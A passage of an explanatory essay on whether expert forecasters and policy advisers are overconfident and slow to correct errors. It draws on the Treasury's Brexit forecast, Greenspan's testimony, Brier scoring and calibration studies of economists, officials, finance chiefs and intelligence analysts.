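# Overconfidence and Error Correction among Expert Forecasters and Policy Advisers

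## The claim and how forecasts are scored

Governments take advice from professional forecasters, including economists in finance ministries and central banks, academics on advisory panels and outside consultants. Much of that advice consists of forecasts, such as how unemployment will change if taxes rise or how far output will fall after a trade dispute. For several decades psychologists and economists have studied how often such forecasts come true and how sure the experts were when they made them. Critics cite this work to argue that experts are too sure of themselves and that their standing protects their mistakes from correction.

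A British forecast from 2016 shows what the critics have in mind. One month before the referendum on membership of the European Union, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, published *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016). In the foreword, George Osborne, the Chancellor (finance minister), reported "a clear central conclusion" that a vote to leave would push the economy into recession and add around 500,000 to unemployment. In the main scenario, output shrank for four quarters. Voters chose to leave, and no such recession followed. The economy grew by 4.9% between 2015 and 2018, according to Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018). Unemployment was 4.0% in the summer of 2018, the lowest since 1975, according to official figures in The Daily Star's *UK unemployment rate holds at 43-year low*. However, Mould (2026), in *10 years on,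 how accurate were the Treasury's worst-case scenarios for Brexit?*, found that the Treasury's forecasts for inflation and the pound were close to the actual outcomes.

Osborne added some of the confidence in his foreword to the analysis. The Treasury had asked Sir Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the work. In one sentence, Bean acknowledged that there were "inevitably many uncertainties", including the future trading regime, and then called the estimates reasonable. Osborne quoted only the second half.

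### The argument

The charge against experts is much older than that forecast. In his *Banquet speech*, Hayek (1974) accepted the Nobel prize in economics but said he would have advised against creating it. He said the prize gives an economist an authority that "in economics no man ought to possess". Colleagues soon correct natural scientists who exceed their competence, he argued, but an economist mainly influences politicians, journalists and civil servants. *Economists as experts* (Angner, 2006) draws on psychology to conclude that economists who advise on policy are likely to be significantly overconfident, given how common overconfidence is, what their task is like and the institutions they work in. Critics also argue that professional training doesn't exempt anyone from overconfidence. Levy and Peart, who studied how economists responded to their failed forecasts about centrally planned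 economies, warn against assuming that experts' motives differ from other people's.

Put together, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. Experts are surer than their record warrants.
2. Credentials and fame do not mark out the better calibrated experts, meaning those whose stated confidence matches how often they are right.
3. Reputation makes experts slower to revise.
4. Authority makes others slower to object.
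5. Published criticism does not make up for this.

Therefore errors in policy advice last longer than they need to.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. Economists could be badly overconfident while the most decorated among them were still the best forecasters available, in which case a minister should listen to them but discount their certainty. An eminent adviser might cling to a bad forecast and do little harm because junior officials argue back. If critics find errors quickly and advisers act on what they find, the conclusion fails even if every other premise is true. The argument depends less on the premise about overconfidence than its place at the top of the list suggests, because even a perfectly calibrated adviser makes mistakes, and those would persist if she would not revise them and nobody dared to press her.

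The conclusion is about error correction, which means noticing a mistaken forecast or finding, admitting it, and changing the belief, model or advice that rested on it. An adviser can notice a mistake and never admit it, or admit it and keep using the same model. Claiming that errors last "longer than they need to" also requires comparing how long they lasted with how soon they could have been corrected. Some errors last because the data take years to arrive, and no adviser, whatever their temperament, could have corrected them sooner.

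### Calibration, resolution and three kinds of overconfidence

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If an adviser is well calibrated, 70% of the statements they give a 70% chance should come true. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when meteorologists had given rain a 90% chance.

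To be useful, forecasts need resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, so nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

"Overconfidence" has caused more confusion, because researchers have used one word for three things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them with examples from a ten-question quiz:

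- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes he got five answers right and got three.
- *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that your estimate is right. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

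The students in the last example are too sure that they did badly, so overprecision need not involve boasting. A forecaster can be overprecise about a recession as easily as about a boom.

The distinction matters because the three kinds of overconfidence do not always vary together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent and reverses less often. Some common experiments cannot distinguish between the kinds. Someone who picks one of two answers and is 95% sure of it when 70% would be right has both overestimated her performance and been overprecise. Muddled definitions are one reason to be careful with the published findings. The review *Are experts overconfident?* notes that some studies find experts overconfident and others find them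 underconfident. The critics' first premise concerns overprecision, so "overconfidence" means overprecision from here on.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now carries his name. Take the gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts:

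Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to statement i, xᵢ is its outcome and n is the number of statements. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gives every statement a probability of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose an adviser gives each of ten statements a 90% chance of being true, and six turn out true. Each true statement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, an average of 0.33, and nearly all of it comes from the four false statements. She would have done better by saying 50% every time, which averages 0.25, or 60%, which averages 0.24.

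The 0.33 splits into two parts. When an adviser gives the same probability p to every statement, and a share f of them come true, a little algebra turns the Brier score into

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

With p at 0.9 and f at 0.6, the first term is 0.3² = 0.09 and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The 0.09 is her calibration penalty for saying 90% about things that happen 60% of the time. No constant forecast can avoid the 0.24, even a perfectly calibrated one.

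The adviser needs resolution to score below 0.24. Suppose she sorts the ten statements into a likelier five, of which four come true, and a less likely five, of which two do. If she gives 80% to the first group and 40% to the second, her score falls to 0.20. This gain of 0.04 is the average squared distance between each group's frequency (0.8 and 0.4) and the overall frequency of 0.6. The full score is the calibration penalty plus 0.24, minus the gain from resolution.

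| What the adviser says about the ten statements | Calibration penalty | Gain from resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% to all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% to all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% to the likelier five, 30% to the others | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 80% to the likelier five, 40% to the others | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The adviser who says 90% and 30% illustrates the best defence of experts. She is overconfident because her probabilities are too extreme, but she still scores better than a perfectly calibrated colleague who cannot tell likely statements from unlikely ones. A government choosing between them should hire her and make her probabilities less extreme. Showing that experts are overconfident therefore does not show that anyone else would advise better.

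Ten statements are a small sample. If the statements are independent, an adviser whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, but six or fewer only about once in eighty. Economic forecasts are unlikely to be fully independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on there being no recession will fail together if one occurs, so they provide little more evidence than a single forecast would.

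Economists often give ranges, and the simplest way to score them is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. If an economist gives 80% ranges for inflation in twenty quarters, about sixteen should contain the published figure. If only nine do, her hit rate is 45%. She claimed more certainty than she had, whether because her ranges were too narrow or because she centred them in the wrong place. Moore and Healy report that in quiz studies, ranges people call 90% certain contain the answer less than half the time. Hit rates are easy to game, since a range from minus 50% to plus 50% will always include inflation in a stable economy, so a fair judge also looks at the widths.

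Neither method works on the Treasury's recession forecast, because the Treasury attached no probability to it. If "a clear central conclusion" meant 90%, the failed forecast scores 0.81. If it meant 60%, the score is 0.36, and the phrase fits either reading. The Treasury published two scenarios, with output 3.6% and 6% lower than after a vote to remain, but it did not say how likely the outcome was to fall between them, and it modelled nothing milder. Meteorologists have long objected to leaving out uncertainty in this way. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes her colleague Allan Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty generally reduces a forecast's quality and value more than anything else.

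### Credentials, reputation and authority

Credentials are formal marks of expertise, such as degrees, academic rank, publications and years of experience. Reputation is what others believe about an expert's ability. Authority is the standing of a person or office that leads others to accept a statement because of who made it. The three often go together, but none of them is the same as skill. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. They give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to events.

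Alan Greenspan's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee in January 2001 helps separate the influence of an adviser's reputation from that of his office. Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which sets interest rates and has no vote on taxes. In *Outlook for the federal budget and implications for fiscal policy*, Greenspan (2001) began by stressing that he spoke "for myself and not necessarily for the Federal Reserve". This formally set aside his office but left his reputation as an economic wizard, which was then at its height according to Axios' *The surprising reason Alan Greenspan backed tax cuts in 2001* (2026). He told the senators that "in almost any credible baseline scenario", short of a major and prolonged contraction, the country would get the full benefits of debt reduction before the end of the decade. He argued that surpluses after that would force the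 government to buy private assets, so it made sense to start cutting taxes. The next day, The Christian Science Monitor's *Greenspan gives tax cut big push* judged that his endorsement "probably assures passage" of a tax cut that year. If so, his disclaimer did little to reduce his influence.

Osborne's position in 2016 was nearly the reverse. As Chancellor, he had authority over economic policy regardless of his standing among economists. He relied on the reputation of Bean, whom the foreword introduces as "one of our country's foremost economists", although Bean had reviewed the work in a personal capacity and the Treasury remained responsible for its conclusions.

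Premises 3 and 4 depend on the distinction between reputation and authority. An expert might want to protect her reputation, which could affect her willingness to revise. Authority affects the people listening, so a little-known official in a powerful post might revise freely and still hear no objections.

### Why advice is harder to score than a forecast

Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler attribute much of the forecasters' calibration to this quick, clear feedback, and contrast it with political forecasting, where outcomes arrive late and people disagree about what they mean. Policy advice has these same problems, as well as others.

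Most advice is conditional. A conditional forecast states what will happen if certain assumptions hold, and if they do not, the forecast is void rather than wrong. In both of the Treasury's scenarios "monetary policy is held fixed", but the Bank of England supplied stimulus soon after the vote. *UK's pre-referendum Brexit forecasts no longer valid* (Schomberg, 2018) reports that in January 2018 the Treasury's top official, Tom Scholar, explained the miss to members of parliament. He said that the forecasts had left out any stimulus and had assumed that Britain would start the process of leaving at once, when it took nine months to do so. He also said that the world economy had recovered much more strongly than the Treasury expected.

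These excuses are not equally good. Misjudging the world economy is an ordinary forecasting error. The forecast did depend on the assumptions about stimulus and timing, and those assumptions proved false. But a central bank is normally expected to respond to a recession, so a forecast that rules out a response gives voters little guide to what will happen. The Treasury did mention policy reactions that it had not modelled, but it singled out a sharp tightening, which would have made matters worse. In the foreword, Osborne told readers that the shock "would push our economy into a recession" and did not mention interest rates. After a miss, an adviser can always point to the assumptions behind the headline, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether she is explaining the error or avoiding it.

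A second difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Treasury's claim was that output would be 3.6% smaller than if Britain had voted to remain. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated output in that case by comparing Britain with up to 33 other countries that had grown at a similar pace before 2016. They found no single best way to weight those countries, so they averaged the results of five methods. In one of the five, a statistical match known as a synthetic control, the United States receives 61% of the weight. Combining this work with evidence from individual firms, they put the loss at 6% to 8% of output by 2025.

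On those figures, economists' forecasts were fairly accurate, and if anything too mild. Forecasts from around the time of the vote averaged a long-run loss of about 4%, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues estimate for the first five years but too small for the full decade. The Treasury's short-run figure looks too large. An earlier calculation that Bloom and colleagues cite put the loss by 2018 at 1.7% to 2.5%, roughly half to two-thirds of the Treasury's 3.6%. All these comparisons depend on an estimate of how Britain would have done if it had not voted to leave. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, calls the paper a serious piece of work but thinks its result is almost entirely wrong. So the recession forecast was plainly wrong, while the size of the error on output is still in dispute ten years later. Judging the forecasters is harder still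 because Brexit was a unique event, and calibration is a property of many forecasts. The National Audit Office, in *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum*, pointed out that leaving the EU had no precedent and that its effects would depend on policies and negotiations still to come.

Advice can also change the outcome. A forecast does not affect whether it rains, but a warning may prompt action that averts the danger, and a projected surplus may prompt people to spend it. Greenspan's testimony rested on official budget projections. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes such projections for Congress every year. CBO (2012) explains that they estimate revenue and spending under the laws in force at the time and are not forecasts of what will happen. In January 2001, CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the ten years to 2011. The government instead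 ran a cumulative deficit that CBO later estimated at $6.2 trillion.

Part of that difference of almost $12 trillion arose because Congress changed the laws that the projections took as given. Within a year the projected surplus had shrunk by $4 trillion. CBO attributed about 60% of the fall to legislation, including the tax cuts of June 2001, and 40% to the economy and technical revisions. Only the 40%, about $1.6 trillion, counts against the forecasters. Greenspan is harder to grade because he was urging Congress to change those laws. He believed the surpluses were large enough to pay off the debt and cut taxes too, but he also called the projections tentative and suggested limits on tax cuts if the surplus missed its targets. A fair score would have to separate his reading of the budget from what Congress did with his advice, which is impossible using the deficit figures.

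One partial remedy is to compare advisers who faced the same event. *Brexit forecasters*, by the British research institute NIESR, found that the Treasury had forecast falling output after the vote, while growth forecasts from NIESR and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were relatively accurate. Although NIESR was assessing its own forecast, all three faced the same world economy, so its unexpected strength cannot explain why the Treasury did worse. The Bank of England's stimulus might explain the difference if NIESR and the OECD had allowed for it and the Treasury had not.

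## How certain forecasters and officials are, and how often they are right

The longest record of economists' stated confidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Every quarter since 1968, economists at banks, companies and research firms have forecast US growth, inflation and unemployment. For some of these, they give probabilities as well as a best guess, so researchers can check whether they were right as often as they expected to be.

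### Professional economists

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, divides the possible outcomes into ranges, or bins. Each economist spreads 100% across the bins. A forecast of next year's growth might look like this:

| Growth next year | Below 0% | 0% to 0.9% | 1% to 1.9% | 2% to 2.9% | 3% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 20% | 5% |

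This economist favours the middle bin, and her confidence in it is 55%. If growth turns out to be 2.1%, it falls in the next bin and counts as a miss, even though she gave that bin 20%. This is fair because she left a 45% chance of an outcome outside the middle bin. If she is well calibrated, her favoured bin will contain the outcome in 55% of such forecasts. If the bin contains it less often, she is overconfident.

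*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) compared confidence with accuracy in 16,559 forecasts. The economists were 53% confident on average and were right 23% of the time. When they assigned 100% probability to a single range of outcomes, they were right only about two-thirds of the time (The Irish Times, 2024). A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), reports little sign of optimism. The economists erred in both directions and were too sure in both cases. More experienced forecasters picked the right range more often, but they were also more prone to overconfidence, which cancelled out the gain.

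This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts made in the same quarter tend to be wrong together, and Philadelphia's panel had answered only a little over 200 quarterly surveys by then. Still, a few bad years can't easily explain a 30-point gap over half a century.

Overconfidence also differs between near and distant forecasts, which the pooled figure does not show. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, and two co-authors measured the difference in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). They used the bins that each economist filled in from 1982 to 2022 to estimate the variance of her forecast, a measure of how far she expected to miss. They then divided her actual squared error by that variance. The ratio should average one if economists judge their own uncertainty accurately. For forecasts between one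 and two years ahead, it averaged between two and four. Because both quantities are squares, the typical error was roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average was below one, which means that the economists were slightly better at forecasting than they thought.

These estimates have wide margins of error. For growth, the excess is statistically clear only beyond six quarters. For inflation, the margins include a ratio of one at every horizon, so the forecasts may be well calibrated. Del Negro also reports that results at long horizons depend heavily on the choice of statistical method. His short-run result is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Moore's pooled one, though they measured different things. An economist can put too much probability on her favoured bin and still spread the rest so widely that her variance is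 large enough. The safest reading is that professional economists are too sure about growth a year and a half or more ahead. This matters for governments because interest rates and budgets take effect slowly and depend on the outlook about that far ahead.

The economists also differ a great deal in how sure they are. The most confident expect a typical error on growth of less than one percentage point, while the least confident often expect more than two. Del Negro's companion post, Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), finds that forecasters' stated uncertainty is related to their accuracy within a year but not beyond that. A minister would therefore gain nothing at long horizons by picking the most confident forecaster.

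Other economists have looked for overconfidence without using the bins. A forecaster who trusts her own information too much will change her forecast too much when that information changes, so an overconfident forecaster isn't necessarily stubborn. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (mis-)behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise too far. They showed that overconfidence would produce this, although strategic motives, such as a wish to stand out, could as well. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the public news available to the survey's members to break down their revisions, and attribute the biases to overconfidence in private information.

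### National security officials

Most advisers never state a probability, so nobody can score them. To get around this, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries between 2015 and 2023. They were attending four colleges, in Canada, Norway, the United States and at NATO, where governments send colonels and senior civilians for advanced study. Over 90% of most classes took part, so the sample was not limited to keen volunteers. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgments, mostly as percentages.

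Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, claiming complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. About one in six scored worse than they would have on average by picking numbers at random.

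The score for the 90% statements, 0.354, has two parts. The calibration penalty is (0.9 − 0.57)² = 0.109, and the other part, 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, is unavoidable for anyone who gives the same probability every time. If the officials had said 57% instead of 90%, they would have scored 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Their "likely" answers contained a little knowledge, but their excess certainty worsened the score far more than that knowledge improved it. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

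He also checked whether the percentages had confused people who normally express probabilities in words. Some officials answered with the standard phrases of US intelligence instead, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Overconfidence was even greater on a smaller set of questions about future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, although those questions may have been harder.

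He found a different bias in another experiment, in which he asked half of a group for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Officials lean towards believing the statement they are asked about. An official would therefore tend to give a plan better odds when asked whether it will work than when asked whether it will fail, so the person who words the question can influence the answer.

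Friedman treats his survey results as a measure of officials' intuition, because they spend much less effort on a questionnaire than on a real decision. He argues that intuition still matters, since first impressions anchor later analysis and leaders often decide in a hurry. That is plausible, but his data cannot show how much of the bias remains after weeks of staff work.

### Finance chiefs

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2010), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed chief financial officers, who plan investment and borrowing at American companies. Each quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked officers to forecast the return on the S&P 500, the main index of US shares, over the next year. Each officer gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it. The actual return should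 have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, it fell between them 36% of the time.

The forecast ranges for share returns were far too narrow, averaging 14.5 percentage points wide. Since 1950, the middle 80% of yearly returns had covered 42.2 points, which anyone could have calculated from past prices. Only 3.4% of the forecasts had ranges wider than that.

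Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited replied, which might have inflated the result. However, the researchers found no evidence that overconfident executives were more likely to respond, and their sample overrepresented large firms, whose finance chiefs were somewhat less overconfident. Poor numeracy might also have inflated the result, so the researchers asked how many years a dollar would take to reach a million if it doubled every year. About half (54%) answered within a year of the correct figure, 20. Those who guessed badly were no more overconfident about shares than those who guessed well.

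Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the share index also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' investments, which they should know about. The index alone may seem a poor test of their expertise, because they do not forecast share prices for a living and their best guesses about the index had no predictive value.

### Forecasters who are well calibrated or too cautious

Some experts are not overconfident. Like the weather forecasters, experienced bridge players judge their chances well. A group of Canadian intelligence analysts is a more important exception, because neither forecasters nor bridge players give policy advice.

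Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts came from real assessments, and the analysts had given each one a numerical probability in the internal drafts. One forecast, for example, gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division established what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not.

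The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits up like this:

0.016 (calibration penalty) + 0.240 (what a constant forecast cannot avoid) − 0.182 (gain from resolution) = 0.074

The analysts' forecasts achieved about three-quarters of the maximum possible resolution. Their limited miscalibration came mainly from caution. On average, the analysts were about 8 points less sure than they should have been, and they hedged more on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts would have been better calibrated if they had been mechanically made more extreme, with 75% changed to 90% and 90% to certainty.

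The researchers had to leave out the vaguest forecasts. About a fifth of the numeric ones were worded too loosely to judge, and others used words such as "might" instead of a number. Counting these cases as toss-ups or half-successes raised the Brier score to between 0.09 and 0.10, which is still excellent. The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. The researchers could code only 2,013 of them because the other 44% were too vague. The coded forecasts were again well calibrated but too cautious. Vague forecasts can't be shown to be wrong, so the records of forecasters who make them may look better than they should.

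Not all intelligence agencies do as well. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. In another study, 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

Amateurs can also be well calibrated under the right conditions. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and Minster (2017) followed volunteers through three years of a tournament in which they forecast world events, updated their forecasts and received scores. Their overconfidence averaged 3 points, and 1 point among those who also had training and worked in teams.

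### Feedback, horizon and review

Economists and finance chiefs remain overconfident even though they learn what growth was or what the market did, so the usual explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration, feedback, is not enough. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, tracked how finance chiefs who answered the survey repeatedly changed their forecast ranges after a miss. The ranges had been about 12 points wide on average, and the executives widened them by 2 points after a miss. At that rate an executive would need about 14 misses to reach a realistic width of 40 points, but she would never get there because the adjustments shrank from 3 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth. Those who started out most overconfident adjusted least. From 2011 on, the share of ranges containing the actual return fell to 24%.

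How often forecasters get feedback may matter more than simply getting it. A meteorologist who forecasts the chance of rain each day sees 365 outcomes a year, enough to notice within months that it rains on only 70% of the days she gave a 90% chance. An economist who forecasts annual growth sees only one outcome a year. After thirty years she has thirty outcomes, several from the same boom or recession, and she can explain each miss by something unusual about that year.

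Statistics on many judgments are harder to dismiss. Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text and a chart showing that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, so the warning closed about two-fifths of the gap, but even the officials who read it would have done better by always answering 50%. Friedman could survey each official only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Few agencies do anything like this, although reading the material took only two minutes on average. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most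 intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

The forecast horizon explains some of the pattern. The Canadian forecasts concerned events within about a year, and the professional economists were too cautious over that same horizon. But horizon cannot explain everything, because the finance chiefs were badly overconfident one year ahead and less so over ten years. Their ranges for average returns over a decade were 9.4 points wide, compared with 12.4 based on historical returns.

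The other obvious difference is that managers checked the Canadian analysts' forecasts before release, often after colleagues and other officials had commented. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers made the analysts careful. This is an informed guess, because they had no comparison group of analysts who worked without review. It fits the finding that the analysts were most cautious on the most important questions. It would also help explain why Friedman's officials, who answered alone and quickly, did so much worse.

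Review helps readers only if they see its results. The Canadian unit removed the numbers from its finished reports, so policymakers had to guess the probabilities from the words. Osborne's foreword also left out Bean's caveat.

### Are the questions too hard?

One long-standing objection is that researchers create overconfidence by choosing awkward questions. Most people asked whether Rome is further north than New York will reason from the weather and confidently say no, although Rome is further north. A quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident, even if the same reasoning works well in ordinary life. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, tested this objection with students. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, the students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers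 instead asked which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, the gap disappeared.

Among the main findings, this objection applies most strongly to Friedman's, because he chose the questions himself rather than drawing them at random from the judgments that officials make at work. A comparison he offers as evidence about officials may instead be evidence about the questions. When he gave the survey from one American class to 775 people recruited online, they were roughly as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the tournament, who had no special training and answered different questions, did much better. Events to which they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, while statements to which the officials gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. These results are what one would expect if the choice of questions partly explained the officials' overconfidence, although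 the tournament also gave people more time and the chance to update their forecasts.

Friedman used more than 250 questions on many subjects, the colleges approved them as relevant, and officials were overconfident on almost any subset of them. It seems safe to conclude that officials' quick judgments are too certain. But the 33-point gap between confidence and accuracy at the 90% mark comes from his questionnaire, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a briefing paper.

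The economists' results are much more reliable because the Philadelphia Fed asks about growth and inflation every quarter, whatever the economy is doing, rather than picking trick questions. The respondents forecast these variables for a living, and a well-calibrated economist will spread her probabilities more widely when the task is hard. An unlucky run of years could still distort the results, but Del Negro found the same pattern when he left out the pandemic. However, the amount of long-run overconfidence changed with the years included, especially for inflation.

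The finance chiefs' results hold up too, although they also answered the same question every quarter and the period included the crash of 2008. None of the 280 who replied early that year gave a range that included the 47% fall that followed. But even in the calmest quarters, fewer than 60% of the ranges contained the return, and the comparison of the ranges' width with sixty years of returns does not depend on any particular crash.

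The same objection can be made against the Canadian study, since easy questions should produce underconfidence. As Mandel conceded in Policy Options, a forecaster who is usually right has little room to be overconfident. However, the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts experts rated harder, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the follow-up, forecasts the agency had singled out as key judgments were as good as the rest. Easy questions may explain part of the analysts' success, but they don't explain their underconfidence.

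### Could it be random noise?

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed out in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that people do not turn a feeling of certainty into a number the same way every time. This random variation will make them look overconfident even if their underlying judgment is sound.

Suppose an adviser considers equal numbers of statements with a 60% and an 80% chance of being true, and can tell perfectly which are which. The number she writes down, however, is 20 points too high a third of the time, 20 points too low a third of the time, and otherwise exact. She writes 100% only for statements with an 80% chance, so 80% of those turn out to be true. Half the statements she rates at 80% have only a 60% chance, so 70% of that group turn out to be true. She looks overconfident, but if a researcher sorts the same answers by the statements' true chances, her answers for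 statements with an 80% chance average 80%, and the bias disappears. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and showed that the same data could yield overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which way the researcher sorted them.

Noise of this kind must account for part of Campbell and Moore's gap. They looked at the bin to which each economist gave the most probability, and random slips tend to inflate whichever number is highest. Slips in the best guess also move the whole forecast off target. Averaging forecasts removes some of the noise that differs from person to person, but recent work suggests that much of the error is common to everyone. Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, averaged finance chiefs' growth forecasts over crowds of different sizes. They estimate that making a crowd four times as large reduces the typical error by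 only about a fifth, whereas it would fall by half if the forecasters' errors were unrelated.

Del Negro's results limit how much of the economists' overconfidence could be due to noise. Noise in their best guesses would increase their errors at every horizon, but their errors within a year were smaller than they had allowed for. Noise would have to be much greater in longer-range forecasts to explain the long-run overconfidence. Some increase is likely, because economists disagree more about the distant future. This objection therefore weakens the long-run finding more than the objection about hard questions does, but does not refute it.

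Noise could explain the direction of the main result for Friedman's officials, but probably not its size. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 25 percentage points more often than statements they rated 10% likely, when the difference should have been 80 points. Noise alone would produce this only if it made up roughly two-thirds of the variation in the officials' answers. The training experiment can't distinguish noise from overconfidence, because moving answers towards 50% improves them in both cases. Noise doesn't explain the results of the paired questions, however, because errors in both directions would cancel out in the averages and leave totals close to 100%.

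The finance chiefs provide the best evidence that overconfidence is more than noise. Their ranges were on average a third as wide as they should have been, whereas random errors would have made some too wide and others too narrow, leaving the average about right. The same executives also stayed overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues compared each executive's range with the volatility traders expected at the time. If the range was too narrow in one survey, there was a 98% chance that the same executive's next one, at least a year later, would also be too narrow. Noise cannot explain the Canadian analysts' caution either, because it makes people look overconfident.

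Suppose an adviser's 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time. A minister who hears "90%" from this adviser should discount it whether the cause is random error or overconfidence, but the cause affects whether consulting more advisers will help. Averaging the answers of five advisers will remove much of the random error, but it will not correct overconfidence that all five share.

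## Whether credentials, experience or fame go with better forecasts

A minister who plans to average several advisers' forecasts still has to choose the advisers, and she will probably look for a doctorate, a senior post, long experience or a familiar name. The critics' second premise is that none of these identifies the better calibrated experts. That premise covers several different comparisons. An economist may forecast far better than the average voter but no better than her own doctoral students, and her television appearances may suggest worse forecasts even if her publications suggest better ones.

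### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017). He recruited 284 people whose work involved analysing political or economic trends, including academics, officials, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. They took part anonymously, so a bad forecast would not embarrass them.

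Most questions had three possible answers. For example, a government could lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, and economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert divided ten points among the three answers, and Tetlock read the points as probabilities. Some writers say that the experts made about 28,000 predictions, counting each forecast once, and others say 82,361, counting each probability in a forecast separately.

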